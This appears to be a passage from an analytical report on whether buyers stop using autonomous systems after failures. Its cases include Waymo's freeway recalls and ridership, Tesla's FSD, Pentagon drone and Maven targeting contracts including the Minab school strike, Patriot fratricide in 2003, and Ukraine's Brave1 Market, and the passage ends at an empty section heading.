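Waymo paused freeway rides in May after its cars drove into closed construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). Freeway service returned gradually from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered another closure, south of San Francisco. Six days later, the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash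 far less than humans*). Two more recalls that month covered all 4,488 of its cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

| Period | Failures and official action | Use and expansion |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to February 2026 | School-bus recall; collision with a child; federal investigation | $16 billion raised; over 400,000 rides a week in six areas |
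| May to August 2026 | First freeway pause; recall of nearly 4,000 cars | Rides in California fall to about 288,000 a week in July and August |
| September and October 2026 | Freeway service resumes in stages | Record month in California, at about 357,000 rides a week; new cities open to the public |
| November 2026 | California freeway ban; second nationwide pause; two recalls; federal review of the school-bus fix | Over 500,000 rides a week on surface streets, in 13 to 15 areas depending on the count |

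The authorities responded differently. In August, between the two freeway pauses, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). The DMV's November order was also much narrower than its action against Cruise, because it still let Waymo drive on city streets. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the latest freeway incidents. That may explain the difference, but so may any greater openness on Waymo's part.

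### Did passengers leave?

California's ride counts are the best test of how passengers react. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the state's figures up to September. Weekly rides reached a high of 330,400 in April, fell to about 315,000 in June and averaged about 288,000 in July and August. They then rose 24% to 357,000 in September.

The fall coincided with the freeway pause. News of cars driving into construction zones may have frightened riders, or riders may have disliked the slower trips without freeways. The quick recovery supports the second explanation, because frightened riders would have had little reason to return just when freeway trips resumed. Ordinary summer variation could also have contributed.

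Weekly rides rebounded to a record in September 2026 but were still about 15% below the level that earlier growth would have produced. The September total was 50% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 238,000 rides a week in September 2025. Rides then grew by about 4.8% a month until April, and at that pace they would have reached roughly 418,000 a week by September 2026. Failures probably explain only part of the shortfall, because Hubbard's earlier analysis found that growth was already slowing in the first quarter, before the freeway pause.

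New cities show no sign of a boycott either. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the service opened to everyone in Dallas in August, after carrying nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list there. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that tens of thousands had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa by September. But waiting lists count only people who want the service, so they don't measure how many others a crash has put off.

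### Is it reasonable to keep riding?

People may keep using Waymo because its safety record justifies it. Waymo publishes crash data for 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. The rate of serious-injury crashes was 95% lower. These figures count every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

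At those rates, a typical California ride of 4.25 miles has about a 1 in 350,000 chance of a crash that injures anyone, compared with about 1 in 62,000 with a human driver. Very few riders will ever be in a crash. A passenger who reads about one bad crash and keeps riding is reacting roughly in line with the earlier example of Bayes' rule, since the record already includes about 180 crashes with injuries and still looks good.

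Waymo compiled these numbers, but independent research supports their general direction. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, than for human drivers. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for humans.

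The record is weakest on the hazards that led to the latest recalls. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it can't show whether Waymo is safer than a human driver in a freeway construction zone. Passing a stopped school bus doesn't appear in crash data unless the car hits someone. Fatal crashes are also too rare to compare with confidence, because human drivers in the United States would be expected to have only about three over 271 million miles. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so older miles may be weak evidence of the current version's safety.

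Riders also can't use crash rates to choose between suppliers. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not publish their driverless mileage. It counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but without Cruise's mileage nobody can tell whether Cruise was more dangerous than Waymo or than a human driver. A company with a poor record can avoid the comparison by not publishing its mileage.

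### Tesla and the people who buy its software

Tesla sells driver assistance to car owners, who must watch the road and be ready to take over. Its basic system was called Autopilot, and a more capable paid version is called Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 because FSD could break traffic laws, and about 2 million in December 2023 because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA later questioned whether the December fix worked, as it has with Waymo's school-bus fix. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations under FSD that covers nearly 2.9 million cars.

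In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida in which a car on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. The jury assigned the other 67% of the blame to the driver, who had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

The number of FSD customers grew throughout these events. Tesla reported about 400,000 active customers at the end of 2021, 800,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.1 million at the end of 2025, a rise of 38% in the year of the verdict. Those customers own about an eighth of the cars Tesla has sold, so most owners don't pay for FSD. Tesla also cut the price, offered free trials and improved the software during this time, which could have hidden the loss of some customers because of the crashes.

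Owners can cancel an FSD subscription in minutes, but they usually have to buy another car to use a competitor's system, which helps Tesla keep them as customers. It also helps that recalls arrive as free software updates. Drivers may also blame each other for the crashes, and an FSD customer who thinks a driver crashed on Autopilot through carelessness has little reason to cancel. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues found that people who read about crashes under shared control put more of the blame on the human.

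Tesla's car sales fell by about 9% in 2025, but it is hard to tell whether crashes contributed. Competition had grown, a US tax credit for electric cars ended that September, and politics probably mattered too. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham et al., 2025) compared US counties and estimated that Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more cars from October 2022 to April 2025 without the political activities of its chief executive, Elon Musk. If that is even roughly right, many car buyers can and will punish a manufacturer. No published study seems to have found a comparably large effect from Autopilot or FSD crashes, or to have linked individual crashes to cancelled subscriptions.

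Tesla also began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in every car. By January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes there, a high number for a small fleet. Tesla continued to expand. Its early riders were mostly invited enthusiasts, so their loyalty is weak evidence of how ordinary passengers would respond.

### What people say after a crash

Surveys do show a public reaction to crashes. In a late 2017 survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 63% of US drivers said they were too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In April 2018, after Herzberg's death and a fatal Tesla crash in California, the figure was 73%.

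Later AAA surveys weaken the case for a simple link between crashes and fear. The share of respondents afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% in early 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before Cruise's crash. It was 66% in January 2024, three months after the crash, and 61% by early 2025. The crash received heavy coverage, but any effect on national opinion was too small or too brief for an annual survey to detect.

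Experiments suggest that people judge self-driving cars more strictly than human drivers after a crash. Liu, Du and Xu (2019), in *Machines versus humans*, found that participants rated the same accident as more severe when it was described as caused by a self-driving car rather than a human driver. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability*, found that people hold a self-driving car's maker partly liable even when another driver caused the crash. Cruise faced a similar reaction in the first hours after its accident, and the Quinn Emanuel report describes how its leaders were preoccupied with correcting the impression that the company was to blame.

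These judgements have had little visible effect on use. Waymo grew from about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to more than 500,000 in late 2026, while most Americans told AAA they were afraid of self-driving cars. One reason is that a robotaxi company doesn't need the average person's trust. In AAA's 2025 survey, 13% of drivers, or about 31 million people, said they would trust a self-driving car. If each took one ride a month, they would take about 14 times as many rides as Waymo now provides. Most of them live outside the cities Waymo serves, but the company can evidently find many riders without persuading people who are afraid.

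Distrust should matter more once self-driving cars are no longer scarce. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second, and he lists a fleet growing faster than demand as one possible reason. If that is the reason, Waymo will increasingly need passengers who are now reluctant to ride, and a crash that frightens them would lose it more rides than a similar crash did in 2024.

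A similar gap between the public and customers exists among car owners. In an August 2025 Slingshot Strategies poll, 35% of respondents said FSD made them less likely to buy a Tesla, and 14% said it made them more likely. Tesla can still sell FSD to the 14%, but some of the 35% may have bought another make of car because of FSD, and FSD subscription figures wouldn't include them.

Public opinion can also change after people start using self-driving cars. GrowSF, a political group in San Francisco, found that support for robotaxis in the city rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in July 2025. By then, residents had shared the streets with Waymo's cars for two years, and many had ridden in them. Opinions are probably less stable among people who have never seen a robotaxi.

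### Did Cruise's failure hurt Waymo?

If the public and regulators couldn't tell self-driving companies apart, Cruise's crash should have damaged Waymo too, through the shared reputation that Tirole describes. There were some signs of this. In February 2024, California's utilities commission put Waymo's application to expand on hold after objections from local governments, and a crowd in San Francisco burned a Waymo car.

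Cruise's crash hurt Waymo only briefly. The commission approved Waymo's expansion on 1 March 2024, five months after the crash. Waymo's weekly rides tripled from about 50,000 in May to 150,000 in October, when it also raised $5.6 billion. Cruise had been its main competitor in San Francisco, and some of Cruise's passengers probably moved to Waymo, though it is difficult to estimate how many. Waymo would have grown quickly anyway, because it was also expanding in Phoenix and Los Angeles and had only been allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco since August 2023.

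Investors were still willing to back one of Uber's competitors, Cruise, after Uber's car killed Herzberg in 2018. Toyota, the chipmaker Nvidia and the startup nuTonomy briefly paused their own road tests in response to the crash. But less than 11 weeks after her death, while the crash was still in the news, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise. Honda committed $2.75 billion that October.

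On balance, Cruise's failure probably helped Waymo, mainly by removing a competitor. Authorities license self-driving companies individually, and people can see whose car was involved in a crash, so they can penalize one company without penalizing the rest. Waymo's marketing encourages people to distinguish it from its competitors. In August 2026, it called the attempt to turn driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", which Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took as criticism of Tesla. But a fatal crash with a child in a driverless car could prompt a legislature to restrict every company at once. No failure of that kind is on record so far, so Waymo's growth after Cruise's crash is weak evidence of how the industry would fare after a worse one.

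## Does the US military stop buying autonomous systems that fail?

The US Department of Defense runs many of the tests in which its systems fail, and its own people sometimes die when those systems fail in use. It should therefore react to failures more strongly than a hospital administrator who never hears about a missed case. But since 2025 its leaders have pressed the armed forces to buy autonomous systems quickly, so spending on them would probably have risen whatever the tests showed.

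### How the Pentagon buys

The Pentagon often first pays for a new autonomous system through a prototype agreement, a type of contract that avoids most of the usual procurement rules. A company builds a few units and the military tries them. If the prototype works, officials can often give the same company a production agreement without holding another competition. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, relies heavily on these agreements.

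A program of record is much more secure than a prototype agreement because it has its own line in the regular defence budget. Ending one usually means an argument with a military service and with Congress, whereas a few officials can let a prototype agreement lapse. Failures should therefore affect buying decisions most at the prototype stage.

The Pentagon can stop buying a system that disappoints it without cancelling the contract or telling the public, because it commits money only when it places an order. News reports usually give the contract ceiling, which is the most the Pentagon can spend. In December 2025, for example, the Navy announced a $392 million contract with the drone-boat maker Saronic, but WorkBoat reports that the Navy committed a little under $200 million at the time of the award.

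### Anduril's failed tests

Anduril, a weapons company founded in 2017, makes drones and a program called Lattice that lets a few people direct many of them at once. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* and Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* described a series of failures, which The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises. In May, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice did not follow their instructions and automatically went idle. In August, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of an uncrewed fighter jet before a planned test flight, and an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

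Reuters also obtained an Air Force summary of tests in Florida that November. An Altius, a winged drone that can carry explosives, fell 8,000 feet to the ground after a plane released it. A second Altius spiralled to the ground in another test soon afterwards.

Anduril replied that test failures are how it develops weapons. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that it runs thousands of tests a year and that journalists had picked out a handful without context. It also said it had fixed the faults. For example, engineers corrected a software problem that had left several boats needing a tow to shore, and testing resumed.

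Anduril's reply is partly right, because buyers learn very little from a test that no product ever fails. But the company has also described Altius as battle-ready, which is hard to reconcile with treating its crashes as a normal part of development. Anduril told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but didn't say how those flights went, and Reuters could not find out how many had failed. Two crashes would be a failure rate of 10% in 20 flights but only 0.5% in 400. Outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to the truth, though the Air Force may know.

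Anduril gave fuller figures for Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter. One spun out of control and crashed near soldiers at a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril said that it fixed a rotor problem and that the brigade went on to fly more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties. It also said the brigade performed 300% more effectively than units without Ghost X. That figure compares having a drone with not having one, so it doesn't help an officer choose between Anduril and a competitor. The Army was still flying Ghost X at a training centre in California in November 2025.

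On the day of the Altius tests, the Pentagon announced a purchase of more Altius drones for up to $50 million. The purchase is almost no evidence of whether the Pentagon stops buying systems that fail, although DroneXL (2025) presents it as a reward for a crash. Officials take weeks or months to arrange such a contract, so they can't have been responding to a crash that same day. According to Reuters, the contract was also for "testing, training and supportability", and the military needs drones to continue testing. Later orders would be more informative, particularly since Ukraine's security service reportedly stopped using Altius in 2024.

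The military also has a good reason to tolerate some failures. Suppose a single-use drone costs $100,000 and completes 85% of its missions. Each success costs about $118,000, so the drone is better value than one that never fails but costs $150,000. Anduril similarly argues that an 85% solution today beats a perfect one that arrives too late. The argument is much weaker for a drone that has to stop an incoming missile, or for software that helps choose targets, because a failure there can do far more harm than the loss of the machine.

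### What was new in the $20 billion agreement

In March 2026, less than four months after the reports, the Army signed an agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. Most of that figure is not new money, so the agreement shows less confidence than its size suggests. It replaced more than 120 separate procurement actions, and the $20 billion was a maximum, not an amount the Army had committed (U.S. Army, 2026). The agreement lasts five years, with an option for five more.

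DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* quotes an Anduril executive who called the agreement "an ordering guide" for federal buyers. At the same time, the company announced one order worth $87 million, about 0.4% of the $20 billion ceiling, for Lattice to coordinate defences against hostile drones. If the Army and other agencies ordered the full amount evenly over ten years, they would spend $2 billion a year, twice Anduril's total revenue in 2024.

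The $87 million order is better evidence than the ceiling. The task force behind it chose the same software that was running the boats when they went idle in a Navy exercise in May 2025, and said its own tests had shown the need for a common control system. But the Army was buying the software for air defence, so its officials may have judged the fault irrelevant or already fixed, and some may never have heard of it.

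In September 2025, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, warned in a memo that a prototype battlefield network from Anduril and its partners was "very high risk" because the Army could not control who saw what on it. Reuters reported the memo the following month. Anduril says the team corrected the weaknesses within weeks. In March 2026, Chiulli praised enterprise contracts in the Army's announcement. If the fixes worked, the Army got what it needed by complaining, without any loss to Anduril.

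The agreement also makes Anduril less likely to lose orders after a future failure. It sets prices in advance, gives larger discounts as spending grows and saves officials weeks of negotiation on each order. The Army says it will still hold competitions for future programmes. But an office that needs something quickly now has an easy way to buy from Anduril, and a competitor without a similar agreement would have to be noticeably better to be worth the extra work.

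Investors weren't put off either. Anduril's valuation doubled from $30.5 billion in June 2025 to $61 billion by mid-2026, according to Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Headlines* (2026). Venture capital investment in defence technology also reached a record $19.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anduril's valuation might have risen further without the failures, but any discount was small compared with the overall rise.

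### L3Harris and the drone boats

The Pentagon stopped one contract after failures in drone boat tests. On 23 June 2025, a tug was towing a drone boat out of a harbour in California when the drone suddenly accelerated, capsized the tug and threw its captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy ended the test early and held a safety stand-down. In another test in July, a drone boat stalled, and a second one hit its side and vaulted over the deck. Saronic had built one of these two boats, and its competitor BlackSea had built the other.

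In August 2025, Reuters reported that DIU had since indefinitely paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a large defence company that supplied control software for some of the boats. The contract was probably one that L3Harris (2024) announced the previous November, for software to direct hundreds or thousands of drones together. According to Army Technology, DIU chose L3Harris, Anduril and the startup Swarm Aero for that project from 132 companies.

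L3Harris's software is less clearly to blame. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* on the June accident. L3Harris's software was programmed to keep the drone 80 metres from every other object, and the drone tried to move away while still tied to the tug. Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released a safety lock. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. Still, software that lets one mistaken message release a safety lock has a design problem, regardless of who sends the message.

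The programme was also in trouble before either accident. In April, a senior aide to the deputy defence secretary replied to a Navy post about the boats' software, saying he sensed changes coming. Both contracts belonged to Replicator, a Pentagon effort to field thousands of drones by August 2025, so DIU had to decide that month what to keep, regardless of the accidents. The accidents may have determined the outcome, or given officials a convenient reason to stop paying for software they already thought duplicated other work.

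Neither DIU nor L3Harris seems to have said publicly whether work on the contract resumed. But in March 2026, DIU gave L3Harris a new contract for a system that launches underwater drones through submarines' torpedo tubes (L3Harris, 2026). Any penalty was therefore limited to one product, and $20 million is small relative to L3Harris's revenue.

The accidents led to safety improvements. According to Manson, the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of which mode they were in, and competing companies began to share safety lessons. Sharing lessons makes all the boats safer, but it also reduces a careful company's advantage over a careless one.

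Spending on drone boats kept rising. Saronic's $392 million contract became public the month after its boat was in the collision. The Maritime Executive's *Saronic Secures $392M Unmanned-Vessel Contract From the U.S. Navy* (2025) reports that the Navy secretary celebrated the company's move from prototype to production in under a year. As with Altius, officials may have agreed most of the terms before the accident, but they had until December to slow down and instead promoted the deal as a model. Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Headlines* reported that the United States used attack drone boats for the first time in 2026, against Iran. Walsh's *The Navy is spending billions to develop a new tool* (2026) reports that in June a drone boat also rescued two soldiers from a helicopter that Iran had shot down.

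The clearest sign that test results can affect orders came in September 2026. The Navy chose Saronic, HII and Galliano Marine Services to build ten larger drone vessels each, for more than $1 billion in total (Harper, 2026, *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M*). The Navy had tested at sea whether the vessels could perceive their surroundings, follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and complete a long mission. Saronic's vessel went through more than 140 scenarios (Schuler, 2026, *Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel*).

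Three other companies with prototype agreements got $15 million each but no production order. If they did worse at sea, the trial moved hundreds of millions of dollars towards better products. But the Navy hasn't published the scores, and the companies may have lost on price or production speed instead. They can still sell through a Pentagon marketplace, so the Navy has kept them available as alternatives.

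### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers identify targets. On 28 February 2026, early in the war with Iran, a strike hit a school in the city of Minab. More than 120 children reportedly died, and a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all. Nine days later, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo to make Maven a program of record.

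| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The Army gives Palantir a Maven contract with a ceiling of $480 million |
| May 2025 | The Pentagon raises the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion |
| 28 February 2026 | A strike hits the school in Minab |
| 9 March 2026 | Feinberg's memo directs the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record |
| By September 2026 | The military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven |

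The ceilings rose before the strike, so the increases were not a reaction to it. The memo came nine days after the strike and could have been a response, but officials normally spend months preparing a program of record because they have to settle who will run it and which budget will pay for it. They almost certainly planned this one before the war. By 9 March, senior officials may not have known what had gone wrong, let alone whether Maven had contributed.

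The memo therefore shows that the strike did not stop a decision already under way. The Pentagon could have delayed the decision by a few months with little disruption, since commanders could have kept using Maven under the existing contract, but it didn't. This is not enough evidence to conclude that its leaders weighed the strike and promoted the system anyway.

Maven's part in the strike is still in dispute. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that US military databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when it was operating as a school. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also traces the error to a record that nobody had properly updated. On this account, Maven passed on a human mistake. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated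 Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Both can be true, because a person can approve a system's mistaken recommendation, perhaps with less checking than they would have done without it. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and the United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike.

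The dispute over blame protects Palantir commercially, because the Pentagon can blame the database or the officer who approved the strike rather than Palantir. The people who died had no connection to the Pentagon, and Iran has no power to cancel the contract.

The military responded to the failure by changing the product. The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Commanders also tightened their own reviews. These changes match the reported cause of the error so closely that the strike very probably led to them. The software changes also gave Maven more tasks, so the failure increased the military's use of AI.

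Maven still cannot correct the official databases, and some defence officials worry that old intelligence could cause another such strike. The buyer also has difficulty finding out how often this happens, because a destroyed building looks much the same from the air whether or not the intelligence was right. This makes a targeting system close to a credence good. Learning the truth usually takes an investigation on the ground, often by outsiders. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm increased, but AI was not necessarily the cause, since the number and kind of strikes may also have changed.

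Maven's funding should eventually be a better test, because as a program of record it will have its own budget line, where a cut would be visible. The Pentagon had drafted most of its fiscal 2027 budget request before the strike, so the fiscal 2028 request, due in early 2027, will be the first prepared entirely afterward.

### Patriot in 2003

The Pentagon has repaired and kept a lethal automated system before. The Patriot air-defence system tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and can fire with little human involvement. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between those incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it.

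These failures met several conditions for a strong response. Everyone could see them, there was little doubt about which system had fired, and they killed the buyer's own pilot and an ally's crew.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in 2005. The board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, that Patriot crews had too little information from other air-defence units, and that the Patriot system relied too much on automatic operation. It recommended giving operators more control. It also judged the deployment a substantial success overall, because Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending.

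Patriot's failure rate depends heavily on the denominator. Two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The rate per sortie matters to crews flying near a Patriot battery, but the rate per engagement is more useful for judging whether to trust the system when it decides to fire.

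The Army changed its procedures and software and kept buying Patriots. More than a dozen other countries have them, and several, including Poland and Sweden, ordered them after 2003. In September 2025, the Army signed a $9.8 billion contract for nearly 2,000 of the latest interceptors. Patriot had no close substitute in the US arsenal, and giving it up would have left troops exposed to the kind of missiles it had just stopped. Replacing it would also have taken years, so even a buyer appalled by the deaths had good reason to repair it rather than abandon it.

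Repairs can also be incomplete. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's response, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army fixed the technology more readily than it improved the training of the people who supervised it. A buyer that has decided to keep a system has less leverage to demand the harder changes, and in this case the Army itself was responsible for many of them.

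### Anthropic's exclusion

The Pentagon can drop an important AI supplier quickly. In early 2026 it was using Anthropic's Claude model, including, reportedly, in Maven. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, the day before the Minab strike, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

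No field failure prompted this decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, so the company lost the customer partly for warning of a possible failure. The government, however, considered a supplier that could restrict or alter a model during a war to be a danger in itself.

Courts have split over the decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law, and accepted the argument that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk.

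The episode weakens one explanation for why the Pentagon tolerates failures, which is that it depends too heavily on its suppliers to leave them. Claude was already part of classified systems, and the Pentagon allowed six months to remove it. The Pentagon had alternatives, since OpenAI announced within hours that it had its own agreement to supply classified networks. Replacing Palantir's whole platform would be harder than replacing one model inside it. But a buyer willing to accept the disruption of removing Claude over contract terms could have accepted it over poor performance.

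### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon has also cut back the office that would tell its leaders about many failures. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the military services would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The services run most of the tests, while this office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress.

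In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He said the change would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The services will continue testing, so the cut may have removed some duplication. But a service that has publicly promoted a weapon has a reason to play down its faults, and the office now has about half as many people to check for them.

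An Army headset shows how such testers can affect purchases, although it isn't an autonomous system. Microsoft was developing goggles to display maps and other information to soldiers. In 2022, the office reported that most soldiers in a trial had symptoms such as headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress then turned down the Army's request for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 headsets and instead provided $40 million to develop a better version. In 2025, Anduril took over the programme, which The Daily Upside values at $22 billion. Microsoft had already stopped making the commercial headset behind the design, so it may have wanted to leave anyway. But the test clearly affected funding, and Anduril could gain from making a better headset.

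Congress most reliably receives independent test results for weapons in large, formal programmes, because the law generally requires the office to report on these before full production begins. Many autonomous systems start under prototype agreements that fall outside this requirement, and the office's smaller staff has less time to examine them voluntarily. The Navy may have excellent data on its 30 new vessels, but members of Congress deciding whether to pay for more could have little evidence except the Navy's statement that the tests were successful.

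## What happens when front-line users choose the weapons?

American officials who order drones rarely fly them. In Ukraine, a front-line unit can order drones from an online shop, see within days whether they work, and order a different model the following week. If field failures ever lead buyers to switch sellers, they should do so in Ukraine.

### How the Brave1 Market works

Brave1, a Ukrainian government agency that funds and tests new military technology, runs the shop, which it calls the Brave1 Market. Since August 2025, units have been able to pay there with "ePoints" that they earn in combat:

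1. A unit hits a target, or completes a reconnaissance, supply or evacuation mission, and sends in video as proof.
2. Officials check the video and award points. Petrov, in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*, gives the rates as 12 points for a casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one.
3. The unit compares products, prices and other soldiers' reviews, and spends its points on what it wants.
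4. The order goes straight to the manufacturer. The state pays, and equipment in stock arrives in about a week.
5. Soldiers can review what they bought. The manufacturer sees the reviews, and so do later buyers.

Columbia SIPA's *Speed & Scale* (2026), which graduate students wrote for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, describes one such order. During the battle for Pokrovsk, Russian drone crews moved to radio frequencies that most Ukrainian jammers did not cover. A Ukrainian unit posted a request for jammers that covered them, and the jammers arrived within a month.

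Front-line drones come close to meeting all the conditions for a penalty. The crew sees the failure and loses a mission because of it, other models are on sale, and switching requires no new contract. Rival makers can usually fill the order, since by one industry estimate up to 60% of Ukraine's arms-making capacity had no contracts in 2025. The hardest condition to meet is attribution, because jamming, bad weather or a pilot's mistake can also make a drone miss.

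### How much the units choose

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* that more than 400 units spent over UAH 33 billion (about $740 million) in points in less than a year. In August 2026, Delo.ua's *За рік роботи маркетплейсу Brave1 Market військові замовили зброї на один мільярд* put orders for the first full year at $1 billion.

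Points pay for a small share of Ukraine's drone spending. Units spent UAH 14 billion in points between January and April 2026, and Brave1's director says in РБК-Україна's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд* that they have spent about 5 billion a month since the spring. That is roughly UAH 29 billion for the first half of the year. According to Delo.ua, the state procurement agency signed drone contracts worth UAH 333.6 billion in the same six months, so points paid for about 8% or 9% of the total.

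Users also choose weapons bought with other state money. Mukhina (2026), in *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist*, reports that one in five drones the agency buys now reaches troops through DOT-Chain Defence, the state's wider online ordering system. Columbia SIPA goes further, saying that units buy the vast majority of their systems independently of Brave1. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the central contracts, but many units do deal directly with manufacturers, and those deals leave no public reviews.

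The shop may also affect the central contracts. Columbia SIPA reports that since March 2026 the ministry has generated its drone requests from battlefield data, and that the procurement agency will use a rating based partly on Brave1's sales and strike records. A model that front-line units stop ordering could then lose much larger central orders too.

### Do bad drones lose orders?

No public data show whether poorly performing models lose orders on the Brave1 Market. Columbia SIPA says companies get more orders when their products perform well, which is plausible, but it gives no sales figures for any product. The published numbers are totals for the whole shop and rankings of units. A proper test would need monthly orders for each model alongside its reviews and failure rate, which Brave1 presumably has.

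Even with those data, a fall in orders would be hard to interpret. The jammers at Pokrovsk became useless because the Russians changed frequency, so a careful manufacturer could have lost those sales as easily as a careless one. Researchers would have to compare models that faced the same jamming in the same month.

A recent Brave1 Market feature could weaken the effect of reputation. InternetUA's *Brave1 Market дозволив військовим замовляти дрони "під себе"* (2026) describes a system for custom orders in which a unit states what it needs and manufacturers bid anonymously. If several bids meet the specification, the cheapest wins. Anonymity helps prevent corruption, but it also lets a company whose last batch crashed compete on equal terms with one whose drones flew well. The unit can still refuse to buy if it gives a reason. So far the system covers only a few kinds of drone, and units must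 pay for them with their own funds, not points.

Without sales by model, the best evidence comes from two foreign suppliers whose drones failed in Ukraine.

### Altius

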